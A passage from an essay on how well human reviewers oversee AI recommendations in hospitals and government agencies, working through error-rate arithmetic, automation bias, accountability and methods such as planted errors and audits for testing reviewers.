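| 500 | 150 | 380 | 530 |
| 100 | 30 | 396 | 426 |

If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of correct outputs that they overturn, review reduces the number of errors only when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

With *c* at 70% and *f* at 4%, the system has to be wrong in more than about 5.4% of cases for review to correct more errors than it introduces. A hospital that buys a better system without changing how its doctors review it may therefore lose much of the improvement.

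Published experiments show a similar pattern. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person reduced accuracy when the AI outperformed people, but otherwise the combination did better than either. The losses were in decision tasks, which include most of what a reviewing doctor does.

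Counting errors treats them all as equally serious. Review in the first example prevents 350 errors and creates 380, so it does more good than harm if the prevented errors are, on average, at least 9% worse than the new ones. That could easily be true if the prevented errors are mostly missed strokes and the new ones are mostly unnecessary scans.

The hospital can also require reviewers to name a specific fact or guideline that the system got wrong before they override its output. If they then caught 60% of the errors instead of 70%, but overturned only 2% of the correct outputs, the total number of wrong decisions would fall to 390, made up of 200 missed errors and 190 correct outputs overturned.

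### Who answers for the result

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm by making bad systems look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he objects that such rules depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, without evidence that they can. Wilson and colleagues quote him as saying that the rules create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. An agency that could not justify letting a system refuse benefits by itself may find it much easier to justify one whose refusals an official signs.

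American federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI and class several hundred of them as high-impact, according to Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Adding a human reviewer can take protection away. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under European data protection law depend on a decision being based solely on automated processing. If an official spends ten seconds reviewing a refusal, the claimant may lose those rights and gain little in return.

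The official may lose as well. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash, except that the operator protects the technology and its makers rather than the driver, by taking the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that poor oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

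The woman's doctor could easily end up in this position. If he follows the system and she has a stroke, the hospital can point out that he was free to override it. Causal power is the one condition for effective oversight that he clearly meets, and it is the easiest to prove afterwards. Liability rules can shift some of the cost to the developer, but they don't help him identify which recommendations to reject.

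Green's objection seems right about untested reviewers, but it doesn't show that removing them would be better. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used a language model called AMIE. They found clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of its responses. One response mentioned an abnormality of the heart muscle that the scan report did not state. Cardiologists overseeing the model caught most of the hallucinations, and the combination made fewer errors overall.

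The cardiologists could check whether the scan report mentioned an abnormality without knowing why the model had added one. The 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists, so it excludes any invented details they missed. The trial supports keeping a reviewer who can compare the output with a reliable record. It provides much less evidence about a reviewer who must judge whether a patient's falls and poor kidney function together justify withholding a drug.

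There are other reasons to keep a human reviewer. A doctor can listen to a patient, notice that she looks much frailer than her record suggests, and refuse to keep using a system that has obviously broken down. The organisation could meet part of Green's objection by showing that a system is good enough to use before relying on reviewers to correct it. Reviewers would then have to catch only the remaining errors.

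### What a reviewer can still do

A doctor who can't check an AI system's reasoning can write down his own decision about prescribing a blood thinner before he sees the system's recommendation. A doctor giving a second opinion can take the same precaution.

Suppose a reviewer is right in 80% of cases and the AI system in 95%, and their errors are independent. The two will agree in 77% of cases and be wrong in only about 1.3% of those. In the other 23%, the system will be right about five times in six. The reviewer should therefore treat a disagreement as a reason to look again and perhaps consult a colleague, rather than assume their own answer is better. If the errors were correlated, agreement would be less reassuring.

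Writing down an opinion first takes nearly as long as working without the system. A hospital that bought the system to save time may have time to do this only for a sample of cases, or for those where a mistake would do the most harm.

The doctor can also check the system's inputs. He can see whether it used the woman's latest kidney test, whether her list of drugs is complete, and whether somebody entered her weight in pounds instead of kilograms. He can ask her about anything the record leaves out, such as whether she fell over a loose carpet. These checks require medical training but no understanding of the software.

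Some patients fall outside the groups on which the developer tested the system. If the tests included nobody with a mechanical heart valve, the doctor has no record of results to rely on for a patient who has one, however confident the output sounds. He can ignore the recommendation and refer her to a specialist. To know when to do this, he needs a clear statement of who was in the tests, preferably built into the software, because a busy doctor won't remember it.

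Referral can also make review more efficient. In the earlier example, suppose the hospital can recognise 2,000 of the 10,000 patients as unusual, and that 400 of the 500 errors concern them. If reviewers check only these patients, and still catch 70% of errors and overturn 4% of correct outputs, they miss 120 errors and overturn 64 correct outputs. The 100 errors among the other patients also go uncorrected. The total is 284 wrong decisions, compared with 530 when reviewers check everyone.

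Finally, a reviewer can stop the system. One strange recommendation seldom justifies that, but a sudden change in the pattern of recommendations may. If the system normally advises withholding the drug from two patients in a morning and today advises it for fifteen, the doctor can suspect a fault without knowing the cause. To act on that suspicion, he needs the authority to switch the system off and a way to treat patients without it. Doctors who have not made these decisions unaided for years may be afraid to switch it off.

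### Testing the reviewer

Hospitals can test a reviewer by planting errors that they know about. They insert wrong recommendations among the real ones, record how many the reviewer catches, and correct the rest before anyone acts on them. If a reviewer catches 28 of 40, the estimate is 70%, and the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) ≈ 14 percentage points

The true figure could therefore be between about 56% and 84%. In the example with 500 errors, 56% would leave 600 errors after review and 84% would leave 460, so the test can't show whether review helps or harms. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 320 planted errors. At one per working day, this would take well over a year with a single reviewer, although a hospital could combine the results of several.

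A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so the hospital also has to measure how often the reviewer overturns correct outputs. If the reviewer overturns 16 out of 400, the estimated rate is 4%, give or take about 2 points. For 9,500 correct outputs, that means between about 190 and 570 wrongly overturned, which is again a wide range. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones, because somebody had to think of them. And a reviewer who finds one every day will be more alert than one who waits weeks for a real mistake.

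That difference in alertness could be large. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest that each satisfactory use of a system increases people's reliance on it, while severe failures are too rare to correct this. Their perspective paper has no new data, but if they are right, regularly planting errors would improve review as well as measure it. Results from a month of testing would then overstate how well reviewers perform once the testing stops.

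In a random audit, independent experts reassess a sample of finished decisions. The sample has to include recommendations that the reviewer accepted, since those cases account for most of the harm from automation bias. An audit uses real cases, so it avoids the artificiality of planted errors. But an audit of 200 cases with an error rate of 5.3% would find about 11 errors, far too few to tell whether review had raised the rate from 5.0%. Detecting a difference that small would take tens of thousands of cases. The auditors may also make the same mistakes as the reviewer, especially if they see the system's output before they decide.

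Override rates take much less work to collect but are much easier to misread. The reviewers in the example overturn 730 of 10,000 outputs, or 7.3%. Overturning the same number at random would leave about 1,160 errors instead of 530. A rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is reading its output. The rate is most useful as a warning. If it falls from 7% to 1% in a month and the system hasn't changed, somebody should find out why.

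Good review requires time and authority, but having them does not show that a review is good. Kasneci and Kasneci observe that when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, human review can preserve oversight in name only. A hospital can record how many minutes a doctor spends on each recommendation, what happens to his other work in the meantime, and how often a manager reverses an override. Such records can leave out a lot. A doctor may have ten protected minutes on the timetable but spend them answering the telephone. He may have full authority on paper but know that the last colleague who stopped the system had to justify it to three committees.

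Kasneci and Kasneci also propose that reviewers justify each important decision in their own words. This gives an auditor something to examine and takes more effort than clicking a button. A doctor under pressure can still paraphrase the system's explanation, which may not describe how the system reached its output. Asking for a fact that the explanation doesn't mention would make it harder to rely on a paraphrase.

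Somebody outside the hospital or agency has to see the results of its testing, or the institution may stop testing as soon as the results are embarrassing. American courts already face a version of the reviewers' problem. Caputo describes how judges who could not assess an agency's technical reasoning came to review its procedures instead. During a Supreme Court case on emissions, Justice Stevens admitted that "when I get so confused, I go with the agency".

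Caputo proposes that courts defer to an agency only if it has audited its AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The agency would keep a file on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A judge can check that an audit took place more easily than he can check a model. But a file about the system alone would leave out the official's part in the decision. If an agency tells the court that an official reviews every case, the file should also show how many planted errors that official caught and how many correct outputs he overturned.

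### The patient's position

The woman with the irregular heartbeat now depends on a doctor who depends on a system, and she can check neither. Judging by the invented figures, his approval is probably worth more than she might expect, even if he can't follow the system's reasoning, and his disagreement is a weaker sign of careful thought. Reviewers accept 9,270 of the 10,000 outputs, and only 150 of those (1.6%) are wrong, compared with 5% before review. They overturn the other 730, and are right to do so in only 350 cases (48%).

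A patient therefore has more reason to ask questions when her doctor overrides a good system than when he agrees with it. The 48% figure averages all overrides, including those based on a vague feeling that the patient is different. Her doctor can base his override on the guideline, which gives reasons another cardiologist can examine.

The patient can ask the reviewer whether he made up his mind before he saw the system's recommendation, what he checked, and what the system may have missed. She can't judge whether her kidney test should change the decision. But if he says that the system gave too much weight to her two falls, she can tell him about the carpet.
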